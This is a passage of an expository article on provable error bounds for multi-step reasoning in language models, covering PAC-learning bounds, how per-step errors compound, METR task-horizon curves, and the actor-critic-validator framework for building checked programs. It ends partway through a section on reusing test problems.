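# Provable error bounds for multi-step reasoning in language models

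## What an error guarantee on reasoning promises

An error guarantee on reasoning is a mathematical upper limit on how often a multi-step procedure, here one run on a language model, ends in a wrong answer. These guarantees take their form from learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much we can learn about unseen cases from a finite set of examples.

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and writes by picking one token at a time. The picking is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs.

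A reasoning chain is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. For example, if a model is asked when a train that leaves at 9:40 and takes 85 minutes will arrive, it might convert 85 minutes to an hour and 25 minutes, add that to 9:40, and answer 11:05. An error in either step usually makes the answer wrong.

Inference-time computation is the work a model does while answering, rather than during training. It can be used for longer chains, repeated attempts, or a search in which one component proposes the next step and another scores it. In *Artificial Expert Intelligence through PAC-reasoning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and colleagues (2024) describe OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 in these terms. They object that both the proposing and the scoring in such systems are fixed during training, so extra computation allows more search but no new learning. Their remedy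 is to use some of that computation for tests. The explanation of why tests can support a guarantee predates their paper by forty years.

### Two different small numbers

In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) set out to define what a machine can learn from examples in a feasible number of steps. Results of the kind he proved are now called "probably approximately correct" (PAC). He used an urn to illustrate the idea.

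The urn holds a very large number of marbles of S different types, in unknown proportions. Someone draws marbles at random and wants the types missing from the sample to make up less than 1 percent of the urn in total. Valiant proves that 2h(S + ln h) draws, where h is 100 for this target, are enough to succeed with probability above 99 percent, whatever the proportions are. With ten types, that comes to 2,921 draws.

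The 1 percent in this result has two meanings. It is the error tolerance, ε, which is the largest share of the urn that the types missing from the sample may make up. It is also the failure probability, δ, which is the chance of drawing a sample that misses more than that share. For example, an unlucky series of draws could turn up the same common marbles repeatedly and miss a quarter of the urn. The confidence is 1 − δ. Valiant used a single parameter, h, for both and remarked that two would be more precise. Later authors separated them.

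The person holding the marbles cannot tell whether the sample was unlucky. δ describes the sampling method across all the samples it might have produced, not the particular sample drawn.

Valiant also notes that the method fails if every marble is a different type, because a small sample then gives almost no information about the rest. The method therefore requires limiting the possibilities in advance, most simply to a finite list.

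### The bound for a finite list of candidates

Suppose the list contains procedures for solving some kind of problem, and a tester wants to keep only the good ones. The derivation below follows *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), a standard textbook.

A candidate is bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of problems. It passes a single random test problem with probability below 1 − ε. If the m test problems are drawn independently, the probabilities multiply, so a bad candidate passes all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). For ε = 1 percent and m = 461, a bad candidate passes every test problem less than 1 percent of the time.

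With many candidates, each gets its own chance to be lucky. The union bound handles this: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. It needs no independence between the candidates. If two of them are near copies and pass or fail together, the sum merely overstates the danger. Writing |H| for the number of candidates, the probability that any bad one passes every test is at most |H|e^(−εm). This falls to δ or below once

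m ≥ ln(|H|/δ) / ε.

For δ = 1 percent, the number of tests works out as follows.

| Candidates | ε = 5% | ε = 1% | ε = 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 93 | 461 | 4,606 |
| 1,000 | 231 | 1,152 | 11,513 |
| 1,000,000 | 369 | 1,843 | 18,421 |

The number of tests needed grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. At ε = δ = 1 percent, a million candidates need only four times as many tests as one candidate, and 46,513 tests would cover all 10^200 programs of 100 characters over an alphabet of 100 symbols. Lowering δ to 0.1 percent adds about 230 tests, while cutting ε tenfold requires ten times as many. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's group make the point about logarithmic growth for Python programs, but add that the time needed to find a program that passes grows exponentially with its length.

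The bound applies only to candidates that pass, and there may be none. The textbook version rules this out by assuming that at least one candidate on the list is perfect. Without that assumption, a learner can only aim to come within ε of the best available candidate, which may itself be poor.

The guarantee also depends on fresh tests. A lookup table with the answers to the 461 test problems passes every test but may be wrong on every other problem. The derivation excludes it only because the tester fixed the list before drawing the tests. It may be impossible to confirm this order for a language model trained on much of the internet. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) studies an evaluator who sees only a model's outputs on test problems that may have been in its training data. Apart from trivial cases, this evaluator can be accurate only if nearly all of the distribution's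 probability is on a small number of distinct inputs.

Some uses do look like that. Riders will ask a transit agency's chatbot "How much is a monthly pass?" over and over, and its answer matters even if the question was in the training data. Talwar also cites a Reddit corpus in which 1,000 words make up nearly three quarters of 4.2 billion word occurrences. Multi-step mathematics or programming problems seem much less like this, since few of them recur word for word, and testing a model on them requires new problems.

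### What the probability ranges over

"The model is right with probability 0.9" could describe two different models. On a set of 100 problems, model A is deterministic and always gets the same 90 right and the same 10 wrong. Model B's answers vary randomly, with a 90 percent chance of being right on each problem. Both get 90 right on average, but a user who doubts an answer can learn something by asking B again, whereas A will always give the same answer.

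Model A's 0.9 chance of being right comes from the random draw of problems. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) states that a deterministic model gives the same response, correct or incorrect, every time it receives a given input. On any one problem, A's chance of being right is either 0 or 1, and the user doesn't know which.

For model B, the 0.9 applies to repeated samples on a fixed problem. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) studies this quantity by following the branches that a model's sampling can take on one input and computing a lower bound on the probability of ending in a success state. It then counts how many inputs have a bound above some threshold. This separates how reliable the model is on one input from how many inputs it is that reliable on, whereas an average score mixes the two.

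The random draw of the calibration set (the problems used to choose a threshold before deployment) is another source of chance, and δ accounts for it. In *PAC Reasoning*, Zeng and colleagues (2025) state that the probability in their theorem covers this draw and any randomness in computing the bound, but not the test problems that come later.

The two layers can be partly merged into a single bound. Before anyone draws the tests or the user's problem, the chance that a candidate passes every test and then gets that problem wrong is at most ε + δ, or 2 percent with the numbers used above. But the bound gives no separate figure for problems that the user, on seeing them, may recognize as unusually long or from an unusual field.

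### Three claims that share a name

At least three lines of work on reasoning attach the letters PAC to what they prove, and they prove different things.

The 2024 framework PAC-reasoning guarantees that a procedure is right on most problems. For example, it might guarantee with 99 percent confidence that a procedure correctly plans at least 95 percent of the delivery rounds from a particular depot. To establish this, the system tests each part of its solution on sampled problems as it works, and it answers "I don't know" if it can't establish the guarantee. Today's delivery round may still be among the 5 percent that the guarantee doesn't cover. "Correctly" also means correctly according to the checks, so an error in the checks carries over to the guarantee. The framework also needs a distribution of problems to sample from. A question that arises once, such as whether a particular bridge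 design is safe, has no distribution until somebody decides which family of questions it belongs to.

Zeng and colleagues' title is nearly identical to the name of that framework, but their work is about saving computation. They route easy-looking questions to a fast model and the rest to a slow one that reasons at length, and they bound how often the combined system departs from the slow model's answers. Such a guarantee might read: "With 95 percent confidence, the combined system departs from the slow model's answer on at most 3 percent of questions." This approach, PAC-efficient reasoning, uses the slow model's answer as its reference and does not check whether that answer is correct. If the slow model is wrong on 10 percent of questions, the combined system may be wrong on as many as 13 percent without violating the guarantee. *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* (2026) openly accepts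 this limitation on the ground that people who deploy a slow model have already decided to trust it. That is a fair description of the deployer's position, but it doesn't address the user's question of whether the answer is correct.

The 3 percent is also an average over all questions, so the guarantee is marginal. If geometry makes up 3 percent of the questions, the system could depart from the slow model on every geometry question and stay within its tolerance. *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) raises this problem and looks for bounds that hold within groups of inputs. It describes a separate guarantee for each input as impossible.

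The name is used in a third way for guarantees about trained verifiers, which are models that learn to judge whether a chain of steps is correct. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) shows that (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε labelled solutions are enough to pick a good verifier from a finite class, provided the class contains a perfect one. This is the same bound as before, with verifiers as the candidates. It supports claims such as "With 99 percent confidence, this verifier misjudges at most 1 percent of solutions from this source."

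When a verifier with a 1 percent error rate accepts a solution, the chance that the solution is right can be far below 99 percent. Suppose a weak solver writes 1,000 solutions, of which 10 are correct, and the verifier accepts those 10 along with 10 faulty ones. It has misjudged only 1 percent of all the solutions, but half of the ones it accepted are wrong. Balcan and colleagues also point out that if a solver revises its work after each rejection until something passes, the later attempts no longer come from the distribution that the bound covers.

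### How a proof differs

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes guarantees that bound false acceptance (a check passing something wrong) for every strategy the answering party might use from guarantees that bound an average error over a distribution of tasks. All three example sentences above are of the second kind. Balcan and colleagues also define a stronger, "trustable" verifier, which falls between the two because, on most problems, it must reject every faulty solution, however the solver produced it.

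A formal proof is a derivation in which each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a program such as Lean can check it. It involves no distribution and no δ. A proof that a sorting program works covers lists of every length, including lists no tester would ever sample.

*Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) describes a case where testing and proof differed. The researchers trained small blocks, on three language models, to answer questions about chains of statements that link people. The block learned the task in 23 runs, and for each run they proved that it answers correctly at every size under stated conditions, such as no cycles. Lean also checked the proof for nine of the 23.

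Another block, which needed two loops of computation for every statement in the chain, failed the proof check. When the researchers let it run until it settled, it was right on all 3,000 random contexts they tried. By the formula above, 3,000 passes give 99 percent confidence that the error is below about 0.15 percent. That bound is valid, but only for the block after it has settled. In use, the answer is read off at set loops, and the check rejected the block because at those loops it is already wrong on chains of four statements.

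A proof covers only the statement proved, and somebody has to write that statement. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's group confine logical reasoning of this kind to narrow domains such as theorem proving and games with clear rules, and Balcan and colleagues note that even putting an informal problem into formal terms can be hard. The 23 proofs are also limited because they take the block's input bits as given. The researchers could only measure, not prove, how well the block reads those bits from a text.

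## How errors build up over many steps

If no later step repairs an earlier one, a chain of reasoning is right only when every step is right. Write ε_i for the step error at step i, which is the probability that this step is wrong given that everything before it was right. The chance that all k steps are right is then

(1 − ε_1)(1 − ε_2) … (1 − ε_k) ≈ exp(−(ε_1 + ε_2 + … + ε_k)).

The approximation works because 1 − ε is very close to e^(−ε) when ε is small. If every step has the same error, the chance of a correct chain is as follows.

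| Step error | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

So an error rate of 1 percent per step gives a 37 percent chance of success over 100 steps. For a 90 percent chance of success over 1,000 steps, the error rate has to be about 0.01 percent per step.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the same formula for length and find that the success rate falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(1 − ε) steps. With an error rate of 1 percent per step, the success rate falls to one half after about 69 steps. With an error rate of 0.1 percent, this takes about 693 steps. On a single-step test, the same improvement is only a rise in accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent, so they argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

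The table assumes that the step error is constant and that every error is fatal. If each ε_i is the error rate given that all earlier steps were correct, multiplying the steps' success rates follows from the chain rule of probability and doesn't require the steps to be independent, although independence is usually listed as an assumption. Multiplying rates measured across all problems, whether or not the earlier steps were correct, does assume independence.

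For example, suppose each step in a 100-step chain is wrong on 1 percent of problems. If all the steps fail on the same problems, the chain is right 99 percent of the time. If no two steps fail on the same problem, every problem has exactly one wrong step, and the chain is never right.

The union bound from the previous section covers both cases and limits the chance that at least one step is wrong to kε. For 1,000 steps at 0.01 percent, this limit is 10 percent, compared with 9.5 percent from the product, so dropping the independence assumption loosens the bound only slightly. For 100 steps at 1 percent, the limit is 100 percent, which guarantees nothing. The chance of failure reaches that limit if errors never coincide, so a better bound requires information about how the errors depend on one another.

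### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the step error stays constant. To separate carrying out a plan from making one, they gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. A run counted as failed at the first mistake.

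All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns. If the error rate per step were constant, it would have to be at least 4.5 percent to cause that drop, which is too high for a nearly perfect first step. The error rate therefore rose during the run.

A model's accuracy could fall over many turns because the text it must process grows longer or because that text contains its own earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers rewrote the chat history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at turn 1 even when the whole history was correct, so length contributes to the decline. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters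 stayed nearly perfect on a correct history but still got worse as the errors in it increased.

Of these two effects, only the damage from length lowers the chance of a flawless run, because each ε_i assumes a correct history. Self-conditioning starts after the first mistake, when a chain in which any error is fatal has already failed. It matters for chains that could still recover, because a mistake the model should detect also makes further mistakes more likely. It can also inflate estimates of ε_i, because the error rate measured late in ordinary runs includes runs that have already gone wrong.

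Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Deleting the history also helped the models that answer directly, but prompting them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

The researchers also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. With reasoning written out, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the product formula holds here, GPT-5's step error was about 0.01 percent, roughly the rate listed in the table for 90 percent success over 1,000 steps. But the steps were small additions that a model can do in any order. Sinha and colleagues consider success at this task necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks.

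### Task horizons as half-lives

Most real tasks don't have steps that can be counted. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. It has AI agents, which are language models with tools, attempt software tasks of many lengths, then fits a curve relating their success rate to task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which this curve predicts success half the time, and the 80% horizon as the length at which it predicts success 80% of the time. Both horizons are measured in human working time, not in how long the agent works.

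Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of the curve, that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute a human would take to do the task. This is a constant hazard in the terms of survival analysis, and it gives the product formula with minutes as the steps. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success.

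This implies that the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord thought this was close enough to the predicted ratio, given the noise in the data.

Claude Opus 4.5 fits a constant hazard much worse. The LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* quotes METR's announcement, which gave a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the original task suite. With a constant hazard, the 50% horizon would predict an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. An agent with a constant hazard and 80% success at 27 minutes would succeed on only 9% of tasks at 4 hours 49 minutes. The 95% interval on the 50% horizon is wide, from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Even its lower end would predict an 80%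 horizon of 35 minutes, which is still above 27 minutes, though the 27-minute figure is uncertain too.

A mix of easy and hard tasks can produce this gap even if the hazard is constant within every task. Suppose that, at every length, 40 percent of tasks are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes for the agent, and 60 percent are easy, with a half-life of 18 hours. At 27 minutes, the agent succeeds on 54 percent of the hard tasks and 98 percent of the easy ones, or 80 percent overall. At 4 hours 49 minutes, it fails nearly all the hard tasks but still succeeds on 83 percent of the easy ones, or 50 percent overall. These made-up half-lives reproduce both of METR's figures. The overall failure rate per minute falls with length, even though the agent does not become more reliable as it works, because the attempts that have not yet failed are increasingly on easy tasks.

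Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote, and repeated runs of the same task suggest that tasks do differ a lot. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reported that, among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined sets of repeated runs across 26 AI systems. All the runs had the same result in 83% of the sets, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent and human time alone set the chance of success. They also found that tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems, so a minute of human time is a poor stand-in for a step in that range.

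Some of the gap comes from the curve fitting. METR's curve is close to 100% success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the fitted slope and lower the 80% horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tests this on Claude Opus 4.6 by replacing every failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose from roughly a tenth to somewhat over a fifth, which is still below 0.32.

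### Does the hazard fall within a task?

The other explanation, besides a mix of tasks, is that agents really do fail less often as they get further into a task. Hamilton (2026), in the blog post *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/λ)^κ), where κ = 1 means a constant hazard and κ < 1 means a falling one. He estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. He took this to mean that agents overcome problems as they go, and that people are better at it.

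This persuaded Ord, who gave up the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Opus 4.5 still puzzled him because a low κ would explain its two horizons, but its estimated κ was similar to those of other models.

A mix of tasks with different constant hazards can give the same fitted curve as a hazard that falls within tasks, so the curve alone can't distinguish them. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses repeated runs instead. If a task has a constant hazard, the probability that two separate runs both succeed at t minutes equals the probability that one run succeeds at 2t minutes. Because this holds for each task, it also holds for the average over any mix of them. If the hazard falls within tasks, the single-run length with the matching probability is longer than 2t, and if the hazard rises, it is shorter.

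In METR's data, Zhao found no model whose 95 percent interval indicated a falling hazard. For the five strongest models on the original suite, the intervals indicated a rising one. That result is fragile, though, because on the newer suite it disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao kept only the tasks with measured human times. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which the data can't confirm. Zhao reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding. The safest conclusion is that METR's curves don't show agents becoming more reliable as they work through a task.

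The choice of curve matters most at the high success rates that error guarantees are about. For Opus 4.5, a half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes implies a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, while a curve of METR's type through the 27-minute and 4-hour-49-minute points implies one of about 7 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

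### The argument that long reasoning must fail

Some people conclude from the product formula that language models can't reason at length. In March 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun presented a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", where "autoregressive" means that each new token depends on the ones already written. Sinha and colleagues cite his talk for assumptions like those behind their formula: every step has the same, independent chance of error, and the model doesn't correct itself. *Faith and Fate* (2023), by Dziri and colleagues, comes from the same period of the debate and examines the limits of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on problems that require combining the answers to smaller ones.

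A stronger version of the argument avoids those assumptions, which are a weakness because step errors vary and models sometimes correct themselves. An error is uncaught if nothing later in the run repairs it. Suppose that, however well a run has gone so far, the next step has at least a probability u of introducing an uncaught error. The chance of a correct result after k steps is then at most (1 − u)^k, even if errors at different steps are not independent.

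Repair lowers u, the rate of unrepaired errors per step, but the chance of avoiding such errors still falls exponentially with the number of steps. A model that errs on 1 percent of steps and repairs nine errors in ten has u = 0.1 percent. It gets through 1,000 steps without an unrepaired error 37 percent of the time and through 10,000 almost never. There may also be a limit to how far repair can lower u, since a model that makes a mistake because it misunderstands something may misunderstand it again when it checks.

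The best reply is that nobody has shown where this floor is, and that u has been falling quickly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its chart about ten months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 12 hours. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. This is evidence for repair, although the horizons don't separate errors that a model repaired from errors it never made. METR has also warned since May 2026 that its suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the horizons provide little evidence about the longest tasks.

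Human success doesn't decay at a constant rate as tasks get longer. In METR's data, people succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks and over 20 percent of 12-hour tasks. With a constant half-life of 1.5 hours, their success rate on 12-hour tasks would be 0.4 percent. (Ord gives 6.25 percent, but he halves the success rate each time task length doubles, whereas his own model squares it.) Error correction could explain the difference, but so could variation in task difficulty or in people's skill.

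The strong argument does show that u must shrink as chains get longer. To keep the chance of failure below a target, u must stay below roughly that target divided by k. Exponential decay prevents meeting the target only if u can't be made that small for the chain length needed.

### Checking each step and keeping what passes

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, work out how small the error must be for one simple kind of repair. The system generates a step and checks it. If the check rejects the step, the system tries again from the last accepted result, up to R times, and it gives up if every attempt fails. (Voting among several candidates and backtracking past an accepted step are different methods.)

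Let ρ be the largest probability that the check rejects an attempt, and α the largest probability that an accepted step is wrong, in both cases after a correct history. The chance that all N steps are accepted and correct is at least

[(1 − ρ^R)(1 − α)]^N.

The steps may depend on one another, but repeated attempts at the same step must be independent given the history. More retries reduce the chance of running out of attempts, but they do not reduce α, because a wrong step that passes the check stays in the chain. If the model can never do a step, ρ is 1 for that step and retrying does not help.

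In a hypothetical example, a task has 100 steps with up to 12 attempts at each, a check rejects half of all attempts, and 0.02 percent of accepted steps are wrong. The task then succeeds with probability above 95.6 percent and takes fewer than 200 attempts on average. If the system started from the beginning after every rejection, each run would have one chance in 2^100 of reaching the end.

A system can meet a failure target δ with a limited number of retries if Nα is below δ. For 1,000 steps and a 10 percent target, fewer than 1 in 10,000 accepted steps may be wrong. The check can be much less accurate than that if the model makes few errors. When the model errs on 1 percent of its steps, a check that passes every correct step and misses 1 percent of the wrong ones is just about enough. When half the steps are wrong, the same check leaves α at about 1 percent, a hundred times too high.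 A stricter check could lower α, but it might take more compute to run or reject more correct steps, and the extra attempts would also use compute.

Their experiments don't test this theorem. The experiments used pairs of unrelated mathematics problems and checked whole answers instead of individual steps. Four DeepSeek models solved the second problem 36.2 percent of the time with nothing from the first, 57.2 percent with its answer, and 58.3 percent with its answer and reasoning. Since the second problem didn't depend on the first, the information in that answer can't explain the improvement. The instructions in the prompts also differed, which may explain some or all of it.

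## Proving a bound by splitting the problem into checked parts

The retry bound of Liu and colleagues assumes an error rate for accepted steps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose a way to bound that rate. Their system writes a general procedure for each step, runs it on a sample of problems, and keeps it only if it passes on all of them. The bound for a finite list of candidates then limits how often an accepted procedure fails on other problems from the same distribution.

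In this approach, a step is a reusable procedure, usually a piece of code, rather than a sentence in a chain of reasoning. For example, to plan today's delivery round, the system would write a planner for rounds from the same depot, test each part of the planner on many sampled rounds, and then run it on today's addresses.

### Actor, critic, validator and oracle

A computation graph divides a procedure into parts, with an arrow from each part to every part that uses its output. The arrows never form a loop, so a computer can run the parts in order. Each part has a specification, which describes what it should return, and an implementation, which produces its output. A delivery planner might have three parts: one finds the coordinates of each address, one computes the travel times between them, and one finds an order of stops that reaches every customer within the promised hour.

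The actor, which can be a language model, proposes parts. The critic tests them by drawing sample problems, running the graph built so far, and passing each new part's output to a validator, a procedure that returns "correct" or "incorrect" for that output on that input. For the last part of the planner, a validator can add up the travel times along the proposed order and compare the arrival times with the promised hours. Checking an order this way is much easier than finding a suitable one.

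None of these tests shows that the parts together solve the right problem. If the driver must be back by 17:00 and no specification mentions it, all three parts can be correct and the plan can still bring the driver back late. The decomposition oracle is whatever certifies that correct parts would produce a correct whole, such as a mathematical proof or an expert's judgment. The bottom-up version of the framework, which builds the graph from the input towards the answer, assumes that such an oracle is available.

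### Adding up the errors of the parts

Lemma 1 turns errors in the parts into a limit on the error of the whole. Let e_i be the probability, over a random problem, that part i receives correct inputs but returns a wrong output. Let e_0 be the probability that the decomposition itself fails, meaning that every part is correct and the final answer is still wrong. With T parts, the lemma is

P(final answer wrong) ≤ e_0 + e_1 + … + e_T.

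The proof shows that every problem with a wrong final answer counts towards at least one term. If every part was correct, the decomposition failed, and the problem counts towards e_0. Otherwise, the first wrong part to run received only correct inputs, so the problem counts towards that part's e_i. The union bound then gives the sum.

Valiant had used the same kind of sum in his PAC-Semantics for logic. *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics* (2012) describes a rule as (1 − ε)-valid if it holds with probability at least 1 − ε on examples from a distribution. A conclusion that follows logically from several such rules has an error rate no higher than the sum of theirs. For example, if three rules each hold 99 percent of the time, a conclusion drawn from them holds at least 97 percent of the time. PAC-reasoning adds a procedure for finding parts whose error rates are small enough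 to add up to a useful bound.

### How many tests the bottom-up version needs

Theorem 1 gives a sufficient number of test problems when the graph has at most T parts and the actor makes at most k proposals for each part.

The first step is to divide the error tolerance ε. Half covers failures of the decomposition, and the other half is split equally among the T parts, giving each ε/(2T). If the oracle keeps e_0 to at most ε/2 and each accepted part has error at most ε/(2T), then the total error is at most ε by Lemma 1.

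Call a proposal bad if its error is above ε/(2T). There are at most kT proposals, so each gets a share δ/(kT) of the failure probability. The bound for a finite list of candidates, with ε/(2T) as its tolerance, then gives

m ≥ (2T/ε) ln(kT/δ).

With this many problems, the chance that any bad proposal passes is at most δ.

If there are 100 proposals per step and at most 10 parts, with ε = 5 percent and δ = 1 percent, then each part may err on at most 0.25 percent of problems. A bad proposal may pass with probability at most 1 in 100,000. The formula gives 400 × ln(100,000), which rounds up to 4,606 problems.

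The top-down version, explained below, doesn't set aside half the tolerance, so it needs half as many. The table shows both, along with the most validator calls the bottom-up version could make at one call per proposal and problem.

| Parts | Tolerance per part, bottom-up | Problems, bottom-up | Problems, top-down | Most validator calls, bottom-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.25% | 4,606 | 2,303 | 4.6 million |
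| 20 | 0.125% | 9,765 | 4,883 | 19.5 million |
| 100 | 0.025% | 55,263 | 27,632 | 553 million |
| 1,000 | 0.0025% | 644,724 | 322,362 | 64 billion |

Doubling the number of parts from 10 to 20 slightly more than doubles the number of problems, because each part gets half the tolerance and there are more proposals to cover. It multiplies the number of validator calls by 4.2, because there are also twice as many proposals to test.

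The actual number of calls can be far lower, since the critic can drop a proposal at its first failure. A proposal that is wrong on half of all problems takes about two calls to reject. If 99 of the 100 proposals for each of 10 parts are that bad, the whole search takes about 48,000 calls, nearly all of them to test the 10 proposals that pass. A proposal that is wrong on only 0.1 percent of problems takes about 1,000 calls to reject, if it fails at all.

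### Starting from the whole problem

In the top-down version, the actor writes the main function first and lets it call helper functions that don't exist yet. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the example of merge sort, which splits a list in half, sorts each half, and merges the results. The merge step compares the first items of the two sorted halves, takes the smaller, and repeats.

The main function can't run without its helpers, so each helper gets a reference implementation, a stand-in that follows the specification but may be slow. For example, a reference merge could join the two lists, then repeatedly search everything left for the smallest item and remove it.

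Suppose a sampled problem is the list [5, 2, 8, 1]. The main function splits it into [5, 2] and [8, 1]. A reference sort returns [2, 5] and [1, 8], and the reference merge combines them into [1, 2, 5, 8]. The validator confirms that the result is in order and has the same items as the original list. The system logs each helper call as it happens.

After the main function has passed on every sampled problem, the actor writes a fast merge, and the critic tests it on the logged inputs, which are the pairs of lists that the main function actually produces. Without the log, someone would have to invent test pairs and might miss a case such as two lists of unequal length. If the fast merge needs its own helpers, the same process repeats one level down.

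Theorem 2 needs no separate decomposition oracle because testing the main function also checks the decomposition. For example, a main function that skips the merge will return unsorted lists even with perfect helpers, and the validator will reject them. If the main function passes, correct helpers give a correct overall result on the sampled problems.

In this proof, a function errs on a problem if it returns a wrong output in any logged call for that problem while its helpers are the reference versions. Suppose no function errs on a given problem. Then functions without helpers return correct outputs on their logged calls. A function one level up therefore gets the same outputs from its finished helpers as it got from the reference versions, so it behaves exactly as it did in the test. The same argument applies at each level up to the main function, so the finished program is correct on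 this problem.

The program can therefore be wrong only where at least one function is wrong. If each of the at most T functions has an error of at most ε/T, these errors sum to at most ε. The rest of the proof is the same as before and gives m ≥ (T/ε) ln(kT/δ), which is 2,303 for the numbers above.

The 2,303 samples are whole problems, not individual helper calls. Merge sort calls itself on shorter and shorter lists, so sorting 1,000 items involves 999 merges. These merges come from one list and may fail together, so they count as one sample. The validator still has to check each merge, so testing a single fast merge helper on 2,303 such lists takes about 2.3 million checks.

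A reference implementation can also do too much. If the reference merge sorts whatever it receives, a main function that doesn't sort the halves will pass. The mistake appears one level down, where an ordinary merge fails on the unsorted lists in the log. The guarantee still holds, but the actor wastes proposals until it happens to write a merge that sorts everything from scratch.

### When more than one output is correct

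The proof of Theorem 2 assumes that a finished helper returns what the reference version returned. But a validator may check only that the output is correct, and many specifications allow several correct outputs.

Suppose the task is to list employees by department, alphabetically within each department. The main function sorts everyone by name, then calls a helper to sort the result by department. The reference helper keeps people from the same department in the order they arrived, so the names stay alphabetical and the main function passes every test. The actor then writes a faster helper that shuffles people within a department. The validator accepts it because its output is still sorted by department, as the specification requires. Every function has now passed on every sample, but the finished program is wrong on nearly every list that has several people in one department. An error tolerance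 of 5 percent does not prevent this, because the main function was never tested on the shuffled output.

This can easily happen in practice because the reference and final versions usually use different algorithms. doubleAI, founded by Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, names PAC reasoning as one basis of its code-optimizing system, WarpSpeed. The company acknowledges in its announcement that "multiple valid solutions exist" for the graph programs WarpSpeed rewrites.

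The cleanest remedy is a specification that allows only one correct output. In the example, this would require people from the same department to stay in their original order. Requiring the final helper to match the reference exactly has the same effect, but it makes the critic reject correct helpers that produce a different valid output. These false rejections could rule out the fastest algorithms.

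Another option is to run the main function again with the finished helper in place. For the example with 10 functions, this adds up to 2,303 runs per replacement, each followed by a check of the main function's output. This method catches the employee bug at once. But if a helper is a call to a language model, it may return different correct outputs on different runs, and the main function must work with all of them.

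The bottom-up version avoids the mismatch in testing because each new part receives the real outputs of the parts already accepted. However, its oracle has a harder task, since it must certify that the whole is right for any combination of outputs that the validators would accept.

### Reusing the same test problems

The count of kT proposals in Theorem 1 assumes that they are all fixed before the critic draws the test problems. In a real run, the proposals for the second part depend on which proposal for the first part passed. If the critic reuses the same problems throughout, knowing which one passed gives the actor some information about those problems.

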